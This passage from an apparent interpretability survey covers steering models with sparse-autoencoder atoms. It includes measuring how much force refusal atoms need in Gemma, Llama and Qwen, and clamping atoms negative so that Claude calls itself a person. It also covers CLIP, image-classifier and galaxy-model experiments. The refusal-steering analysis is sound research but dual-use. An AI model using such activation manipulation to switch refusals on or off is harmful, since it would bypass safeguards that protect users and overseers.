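Leaving out the atoms that never reached the threshold removes the hardest cases, which an experimenter would most like to predict. Including them weakens the correlation in layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B from −0.512 to −0.222. In layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, where only two atoms failed to reach the threshold, including them leaves the correlation almost unchanged at −0.523.

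The share of atoms that never reached the threshold also depends on the threshold. For the larger SAE, it rose from 3% to 30% as the required increase rose from 5 points to 20. These atoms didn't produce the required increase within the range of strengths tested, which is not enough to count them as write-inert.

### How far the prediction can be trusted

A rank correlation measures only whether crowded atoms tend to come earlier in the order. When Khan and colleagues tried to predict the logarithm of α*, their model explained between 0% and 7% of the variance in most conditions. In layer 36 of Gemma-2-9B, it did worse than guessing the average every time. The coarse grid partly explains these results. In the first row of the table, 87 of the 88 atoms that reached the threshold had an α* of 2, 3 or 5, which leaves little variation to predict. Density can help researchers choose which atoms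 to try first, but they can't use it to set the forced value.

The refusal counts are also uncertain. Khan and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", and checked this method against a separate judge on 160 answers. Nearly all the answers it counted were genuine refusals, but it found only 57.5% of the refusals. If that rate held at every strength, a measured increase of 10 points would correspond to a true increase of about 17. Khan and colleagues argue that the real correlation is therefore probably stronger than the one they report, which would follow if the missed refusals were unrelated to the choice of atom. But an atom that makes the model decline without using any of the listed phrases would appear to need more force than it does.

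Another problem is that filtering out incoherent text can raise the measured refusal rate even when steering adds no refusals. Khan and colleagues dropped answers that were very short, repeated one token many times or had very low probability under the unsteered model. At layer 20, this removed about 24% of the answers. Suppose that a model refuses 40 of 100 prompts without steering, and that a push adds no refusals but turns 24 of the other answers into incoherent text. The filter leaves 40 refusals among 76 answers, so the measured rate rises from 40% to 53% and the atom passes the threshold. Counting refusals as a share of all 100 prompts would avoid this.

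The relationship did not hold in a fourth model, Qwen3-8B. Among the 98 atoms that reached the threshold, the correlation was close to zero. With the 15 others included, it was positive, at 0.275, so crowded atoms were less likely to reach the threshold in this model. Khan and colleagues attribute this partly to the SAE's selection rule, BatchTopK, which chooses the highest pre-activations across a whole batch of tokens instead of applying a threshold to each atom. The rule cannot be the full explanation, because the Llama SAEs also use it and gave negative correlations. Khan and colleagues also mention that some unusually large activations were filtered out when the Qwen SAE was trained.

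### Why crowded atoms may be easier to steer with

Khan and colleagues propose that crowded atoms need less force because the push also reaches overlapping neighbours that promote the same behaviour.

Suppose an atom has four neighbours, each with a cosine of 0.3 to it, and refusals depend equally on the components along all five directions. One unit of the atom then contributes 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 towards refusing, compared with 1 for an isolated atom. If the model refuses once the total reaches 6.6, the atom with neighbours causes a refusal at a coefficient of 3 and the isolated one at 6.6. This difference arises only if the neighbours are relevant to refusals. Neighbours that represented cookery would change how the model writes about food but would not affect refusals.

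To check this, Khan and colleagues averaged the directions of the selected atoms in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and used the result as a refusal direction. The neighbours of atoms that were easy to steer with had a mean cosine of 0.129 with this direction, compared with 0.038 for the neighbours of atoms that were hard to steer with. This fits the proposal but doesn't test it independently. A cluster of similar atoms in the selected set moves the average towards itself, so those atoms and their neighbours will be close to the average whether or not it is related to refusal. A direction computed from the activations on refused and accepted requests would be a better test.

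If the explanation is right, a low α* makes an atom convenient to steer with but is weak evidence for its label, because part of the effect comes from neighbouring atoms. The experiment then tests a whole region of the dictionary. An isolated atom that works only at a higher coefficient may be better evidence for a specific label, provided the larger push doesn't damage the text.

### Side effects at equal force and at equal effect

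Khan and colleagues did not measure side effects, but they define two metrics for later work. One is the mean absolute change in scores on unrelated benchmarks, and the other is the share of those benchmarks whose scores change by more than a set amount. They plan to apply both at a shared coefficient of 1 and at each atom's own α*.

The choice of coefficient can reverse the ranking of atoms by side effects. Suppose a crowded atom has an α* of 2 and lowers an unrelated score by 1 point per unit, while an isolated atom has an α* of 5 and lowers it by 0.5 points per unit. At a coefficient of 1, the crowded atom lowers the score twice as much. When each atom is set to its α*, so that both have the same effect on refusals, the crowded atom lowers the score by 2 points and the isolated one by 2.5. Comparing atoms at equal effect is more useful for choosing between them, while comparing them at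 the same coefficient shows which is riskier to disturb slightly.

O'Brien and colleagues reported in 2024 that amplifying a refusal atom in Phi-3 Mini also lowered the model's scores on general benchmarks. A test limited to harmful requests would not have shown this drop, because a model that answers everything worse can look safer on prompts it should refuse.

In Xie's results, steering Gemma-2-9B along a difference of means raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 22.4% to 58.7% but lowered it on SVAMP, a set of simpler word problems, from 64.7% to 56.0%. The steering made the model begin its answers with "First". An unsteered model that began with the same word scored 58.2% on GSM8K and 57.4% on SVAMP, so that word may account for most of both changes. Measuring only the vector's immediate effect on other features might have revealed neither change.

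### Forcing an atom below zero

Templeton and colleagues also clamped atoms to negative values, which the encoder never produces. One of their atoms fires on dialogue and the idea of an assistant. When they clamped it to −2 times its maximum activation, Claude 3 Sonnet answered "Who are you?" with "I am a person who is here to help you" instead of saying that it was an AI made by Anthropic.

Clamping an atom to −2M, where M is its maximum activation, is a much larger change than ablating it. If the atom is at M, ablation moves the model's activation by −M along the atom's direction, while clamping moves it by −3M. The first third of that movement removes the atom's own contribution, and the rest adds a vector that the atom never produces in ordinary use. On an input where the atom is inactive, the whole effect of a negative value comes from this added vector.

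The added part can have two effects, which another invented example shows separately. Suppose the later layers measure "assistant" along the atom's direction, and an opposite feature, "human speaker", lies along the same line. The atom contributes 10 units and other atoms contribute 15. Each feature registers only the part of its component that exceeds 4 units.

| Forced value | Total along the direction | "Assistant" output | "Human speaker" output |
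|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (unchanged) | 25 | 21 | 0 |
| 0 (ablation) | 15 | 11 | 0 |
| −10 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| −15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −20 | −5 | 0 | 1 |
| −30 | −15 | 0 | 11 |

Ablation removes only about half of the "assistant" output because other atoms also contribute to it. Forcing the atom to negative values down to −15 cancels those contributions, and values beyond about −19 turn on the opposite feature. A single test at −20 would show that the model had stopped behaving like an assistant and started to sound human, but not that these are separate changes. Testing several values between zero and −20 would show whether the assistant behavior disappears before the model starts to sound human. Claude's reply as "a person who is here to help you" could come from either stage.

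The code-error atom is the best case for testing both signs. Forcing it to a positive value made Claude produce a false error, and forcing it to −5 times its maximum made Claude overlook a misspelled variable. When Templeton and colleagues kept the negative value but added another input marker to the end of the prompt, the model rewrote the function with the spelling corrected, though they found that this result depended on the exact prompt. With a match sign of plus, errors should increase for positive values and decrease for negative ones, and both occurred.

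Testing both signs therefore provides a useful control, because general damage to the text often has the same effect whichever way the push points. If Δ(c) is the change in the target feature at a forced value of c, on inputs where the atom is silent, it splits into two parts:

- the part that reverses with the sign = [Δ(c) − Δ(−c)] / 2
- the part that does not = [Δ(c) + Δ(−c)] / 2

If a positive push raises a score by 4 and the opposite push raises it by 2, only 1 point of the 4-point rise reverses with the sign of the push. The other 3 points do not depend on the sign, so they make up most of the apparent effect. This calculation only works if the score can both rise and fall. A feature that is absent from the text cannot become rarer, so the experimenter should use logits, or inputs where the feature is sometimes present.

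Khan and colleagues used positive coefficients for all their measurements of α*. Their selection could have included atoms that make the model more compliant, because it counted changes in the next-token probabilities in either direction. Such an atom would appear in the results as never reaching the threshold, even if a negative coefficient raised refusals sharply. This is the same sign error as in Bal's toy model, but no software test would catch it here because the true sign is unknown.

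In layer 36 of Gemma-2-9B, Khan and colleagues found that refusals fell substantially at a coefficient of −20 for the atoms that had never reached the threshold. They take this as evidence that the atoms respond and only need a larger positive coefficient. The drop does suggest that these atoms have the expected sign. But at a coefficient of 20, their keyword method agreed with the judge on only half of the answers, because the text had often collapsed into repetition, which contains no refusal phrases. If the text also collapsed at −20 and some of it got past the filter, refusals would appear to fall for any atom.

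Negative values are also easy to overlook when choosing atoms. An atom that fires more on the texts without the feature can have a negative coefficient in the difference of means. Passing that difference through the encoder hides the negative coefficient, because the selection rule sets negative pre-activations to zero. To see both signs, the experimenter has to encode the two sets of texts separately and then subtract the codes.

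Xie's selection method compares the codes with and without the instruction, but keeps only the atoms that the instruction brings into the top five. For small letters, there were two such atoms, and Xie steered with both. Two others, one labelled as code for handling data requests and the other as formatted questions and answers, dropped out of the top five when the instruction was present. They may have dropped out only because other atoms were more active. But if the instruction works partly by making these two less active, clamping them to zero or below could also steer the model.

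## Experiments in models of images and astronomical data

An image classifier gives each class a probability, and a model of galaxies can estimate brightness in physical units. When researchers force an atom on in such a model, they can measure the change in the target feature directly from the output, without a word list or a judge. These outputs can often fall as well as rise, so a push with the wrong sign is easier to notice.

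### Steerability in CLIP

CLIP has two networks, one that turns an image into a vector and one that does the same for a word or caption, and it is trained to make the vectors of matching images and text similar. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs on every layer of the image network, a transformer that cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. They compared each image with 5,000 words and used a softmax to give every word a probability. They then forced one atom's code value to the same number at every patch and recorded how the probabilities changed.

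Their measure, steerability, is the squared change in probability, averaged over images. With the sum over words written out, as their explanation implies, it is:

S = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_v (p̃_iv − p_iv)²

Here N is the number of images, and p_iv and p̃_iv are the probabilities of word v for image i before and after forcing the atom on. If all the words start with tiny probabilities and forcing the atom on spreads the probability equally over n words, S is about n × (1/n)² = 1/n. An atom that moves nearly all of CLIP's probability onto "dragon" scores about 1, and one that divides it equally among 20 words scores about 0.05.

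Joseph and colleagues call an atom steerable if S exceeds 0.10, which is equivalent to spreading the probability evenly over fewer than ten words. Typically 10–15% of atoms in the deeper layers were steerable. In layer 11, the last layer, 1,322 of the 12,000 atoms they tested (11%) were steerable, and steering with about 100 of them put nearly all the probability on a single word.

Steerability is measured without a target feature, so a high score can't confirm an atom's label. An atom labelled "dragon" would also score about 1 if it made CLIP assign nearly all its probability to "carrot". The score also doesn't depend on whether the promoted words are related. Joseph and colleagues point out that an atom that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally scores the same as one that promotes two synonyms. A coherent atom can also score badly if the vocabulary has many words for its subject,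 or no exact word. One atom promoted "sand", "desert", "beach" and "ground" without strongly favoring any of them, and Joseph and colleagues think the vocabulary lacked its true concept.

They used a forced value of 150 because larger values had no further effect. The normalisation described earlier would explain this, and it also means the original image may have little influence on the result at 150. In the last layer, the atom is little more than a projection away from the word probabilities, so the test there mostly measures how close the atom's direction is to particular words' vectors.

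### Atoms compared with neurons

Joseph and colleagues also forced individual neurons, which here are single coordinates of the residual stream. In layer 11, they could reach about 50 words with a quarter of the 768 neurons (about 192) and about 550 words with a quarter of the 49,152 atoms (about 12,000). They reached more words with atoms, but only about one for every 22 atoms, compared with one for every 4 neurons.

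Many atoms probably promote the same words, so these ratios don't show that a typical neuron is better. Joseph and colleagues found that similar proportions of atoms and neurons were steerable, and that some neurons steered as strongly as atoms. The SAE's advantage is that it supplies many more directions to try. Forcing 12,000 random directions on would show how much of the SAE's wider coverage comes from the number of directions alone.

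In the same study, Joseph and colleagues also tested ablation on a task in which CLIP classified celebrity photographs by gender. They ablated atoms that fire more on blond faces, to stop CLIP from relying on hair colour. In the best layers, accuracy on the group that CLIP classified worst rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, while ablating random atoms left it almost unchanged. All the reported percentages for this group are multiples of 1/180, which suggests that the group contains 180 faces and that CLIP classified six more of them correctly.

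### The signed coefficient in SALVE

*SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) steers ResNet-18, an image classifier trained here to recognise ten easily distinguished classes, such as churches and golf balls. The autoencoder takes as input the activation just before the final classification layer. Its encoder is linear, with a penalty on large code values but no selection rule, so code values can be negative, and an atom may represent churches by being strongly negative on them.

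Flovik computes each atom's mean code value μ over the images of a class and picks the atom with the largest absolute mean. To suppress the class, he adds the atom's decoder direction multiplied by

β_l = −β · sign(μ)

where β is a positive strength. The minus sign is there because the aim is suppression, and forcing the class on would require +β · sign(μ).

Suppose an atom has a mean code value μ of −4 on churches, and each unit of its direction lowers the church score by 0.5, so the atom contributes +2 to that score before steering. With β = 3, Flovik's rule adds 3 units, which raises the code value from −4 to −1 and reduces the contribution from 2 to 0.5. If the rule ignored the sign of μ, the experimenter would subtract 3 units to suppress the class, and the contribution would rise to 3.5. If the model already classified nearly every church correctly, its accuracy could hardly increase,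 and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that the atom had no effect, as with the sign error in Bal's toy model.

Flovik's steering, with the correct sign, reduced accuracy on churches to almost zero and left accuracy on the other classes largely unchanged. This is an easier test than forcing an atom in the middle of a network, because only a linear classification layer follows the atom.

The rule depends on the encoder giving signed code values. In an ordinary SAE, a read-inert atom would have a class average of zero, so the rule would apply no push, and the match sign would have to come from the atom's direction. Even with signed codes, the class average can have the wrong sign if an atom is positive on every class. For example, an atom that averages 2 on churches and 5 on everything else distinguishes churches by being low, but its average on churches is still positive. Subtracting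 the average over all classes first would give the right sign.

### A galaxy model and its detection map

AION-1 is a transformer trained on more than 200 million astronomical objects. Its inputs include images and a detection map, which marks the pixels that belong to detected objects. In *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, Kendiukhov (2026) moved the map by 25 pixels without changing the image. The model's median estimate of a galaxy's brightness in green light fell from 6.71 to 1.55 nanomaggies. Much of the estimate therefore depends on whether the map marks an object at the centre.

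This gives a steering test with a known cause and a physical target. The experimenter supplies a displaced map, pushes on the activation partway through the network, and measures how much of the lost brightness returns:

recovery = (steered − displaced) / (true − displaced)

Using the medians above, a steered estimate of 4.13 would be a recovery of 50%.

Kendiukhov first trained an SAE with 8,192 atoms, 32 of them active at a time, on activations from the sixth of the encoder's twelve blocks. The SAE left 3.2% of the variance unexplained. Principal component analysis (PCA), which describes activations using the perpendicular directions along which they vary most, left 24.2% with the same number of components. Some atoms fired much more with a correct map than with a displaced one. Kendiukhov combined the most selective of these into a steering vector, so the experiment tests them as a group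 and its results don't apply to any single atom.

Kendiukhov tested 15 SAEs to avoid drawing a conclusion from only one. Nine combined each of three dictionary sizes (2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 atoms) with each of three numbers of active atoms (16, 32 and 64). The other six used 32 active atoms, with two new random seeds for each dictionary size. All the steering vectors had the same length, and Kendiukhov tested them on the same 192 objects at a strength chosen in advance.

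| Source of the steering vector | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Random direction | 13.4% |
| SAE atoms, 15 dictionaries | 26.0–74.7%, median 52.2% |
| Difference of means between correct and displaced maps | 64.3% |
| PCA with 16, 32 or 64 components | 68.1%, 72.4%, 73.4% |

Every dictionary did better than the random direction, so selective firing was some guide to the atoms' effects. But only two dictionaries beat the difference of means, and only one beat PCA with the same number of components. The difference of means has an advantage here because it is the average change that displacing the map causes, so adding it back nearly undoes that change.

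A random direction produced 13.4% recovery, so part of the recovery does not depend on the direction chosen. At higher strengths, the random direction produced as much as 48%, which is why Kendiukhov did not compare the methods at their peaks. Measuring a physical quantity removes the need for a judge, but brightness can still rise because of general disturbance to the model. Recovery measures only brightness, so a vector that restored it while distorting the model's estimate of a galaxy's distance would still score well.

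### Why one dictionary may not represent the next

The repeated runs show how much the random seed alone can change the result. All nine dictionaries in this table have 32 active atoms.

| Atoms in dictionary | Variance unexplained | Recovery with each of three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 4.9% | 62.8%, 63.9%, 45.5% |
| 8,192 | 3.1–3.2% | 31.5%, 26.0%, 34.2% |
| 32,768 | 4.8–5.1% | 54.2%, 69.7%, 52.2% |

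With 2,048 atoms, changing only the seed moved recovery by 18.4 points, more than the 12.1 points by which the median dictionary trailed the difference of means. Someone who trained only the first 8,192-atom dictionary would have concluded that SAE atoms steer half as well as a difference of means, or that they steer better if they had trained only the best dictionary, with 32,768 atoms and 16 active. The best result comes from one seed and is the highest of 15, so a repeat would probably score lower.

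Across the three sizes, the standard deviation between seeds is about 8.5 points, so estimating one setting's average recovery to within 5 points with 95% confidence would take about eleven seeds. Dictionary size also seems to matter, because all three dictionaries with 8,192 atoms did worse than the six others in the table, though recovery doesn't simply rise or fall with size.

Good reconstruction did not predict good steering. The three dictionaries with 8,192 atoms reconstruct best in the table and steer worst. Across all 15 dictionaries, the correlation between unexplained variance and recovery is about 0.33, so worse reconstruction went with slightly better steering, but the sample is too small to distinguish this from no relationship.

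One reason is that reconstruction constrains the sum of the atoms' contributions but not how the SAE divides that sum among them. Suppose the later layers detect an object at the centre along the direction (1, 0). One dictionary has an atom in exactly this direction, while another has the atoms (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8) and reconstructs (1, 0) by giving them code values of 0.8 and 0.6. Pushing one unit along the first dictionary's atom adds 1 to the relevant component. The same push along one of the second dictionary's atoms adds only 0.8 or 0.6 and also changes something unrelated. When the SAE may use 32 active atoms, training penalises the extra one only weakly, if at all. A different seed can therefore lead to a different division, and the selection step may then pick atoms that only partly point in the useful direction.

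Reconstruction error also gives most weight to the directions in which the activations vary most. A direction with little variance can strongly affect the brightness estimate, and an SAE could reconstruct it badly while still explaining 97% of the total variance.

Kendiukhov tested only one layer and chose atoms by the difference in their firing. Choosing them by their measured effects might improve recovery and reduce the spread, just as filtering by output score improved steering in language models. Training was not exactly reproducible on Kendiukhov's hardware, so some of the difference between seeds would occur even with a fixed seed.

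Flovik found much more stability. Ten autoencoders trained with different seeds learned different atoms, but suppressing a class with each one gave nearly identical curves. That experiment used SALVE's main method, which permanently scales the final layer's weights instead of changing activations. It also had an easier target, a distinct class just before a linear classifier. Accuracy can reach zero there even if the edits differ somewhat. Stability therefore has to be checked for each target and method.

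### Changing one attribute in the image

Image models also allow a more controlled test of what activates an atom. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used an image-editing model to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute. They made 2,933 pairs of bird photographs in which, for example, a plain breast becomes spotted, and 2,534 pairs of everyday scenes in which an object, such as an umbrella, disappears.

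They matched each human annotation to up to three atoms by comparing when the atoms fire with when the annotation applies. They then checked whether any matched atom fired before and after the edit. The score is the change in firing rate for the added attribute minus the change for the removed one. If atoms for "spotted" fire on 10% of the original images and 60% of the edited ones, while atoms for "plain" drop from 70% to 30%, the score is 0.5 − (−0.4) = 0.9.

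Trained SAEs scored well above zero, while an untrained SAE and random activations scored near zero. Better matches on ordinary photographs did not always mean a better response to the edits. For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's vectors for the bird photographs, the match with annotations improved up to 2,048 atoms, but the response to edits peaked in much smaller dictionaries and then fell sharply. Some atoms in the larger dictionaries probably fired on things that often appear with the attribute. One atom matched to "sports ball" fired most strongly on tennis scenes, including one with no visible ball.

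Atoms matched to attributes that the edit should not have changed still switched on or off in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes, which Klotz and colleagues consider low. Faulty edits may account for some of this switching, since they estimate that up to about 10% of the bird pairs that passed their automatic check without human review are faulty. The score does not measure changes in strength, so an atom whose code value rises from 2 to 9 counts as unchanged.

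Klotz and colleagues describe the result as causal alignment. The edit tests whether changing the image changes the atom's activation, but not whether changing that activation changes the model's output.

| | Editing the image | Forcing the atom |
|---|---|---|
| What the experimenter changes | one attribute of the input | the atom's code value |
| What the experimenter measures | whether the atom fires | the model's output |
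| What the result depends on | the earlier layers and the encoder | the decoder direction and the later layers |
| An atom that is only read-inert | fails | passes with the right sign and size |
| An atom that is only write-inert | passes | fails |

Klotz and colleagues suggest that future work could force their matched atoms to see whether the atoms control a classifier trained on the attributes. The image pairs could supply the forced value. If an atom's code value rises from 0 to 6 when a bird's breast becomes spotted, the experimenter could force it to 6 on the original photograph and compare the classifier's response with its response to the edited photograph. That would test the atom at a size and sign that the encoder produces. If the edited photograph raised the probability of "spotted" by 60 percentage points and the forced atom raised it by 15, the atom's direction alone would reproduce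 about a quarter of the effect.
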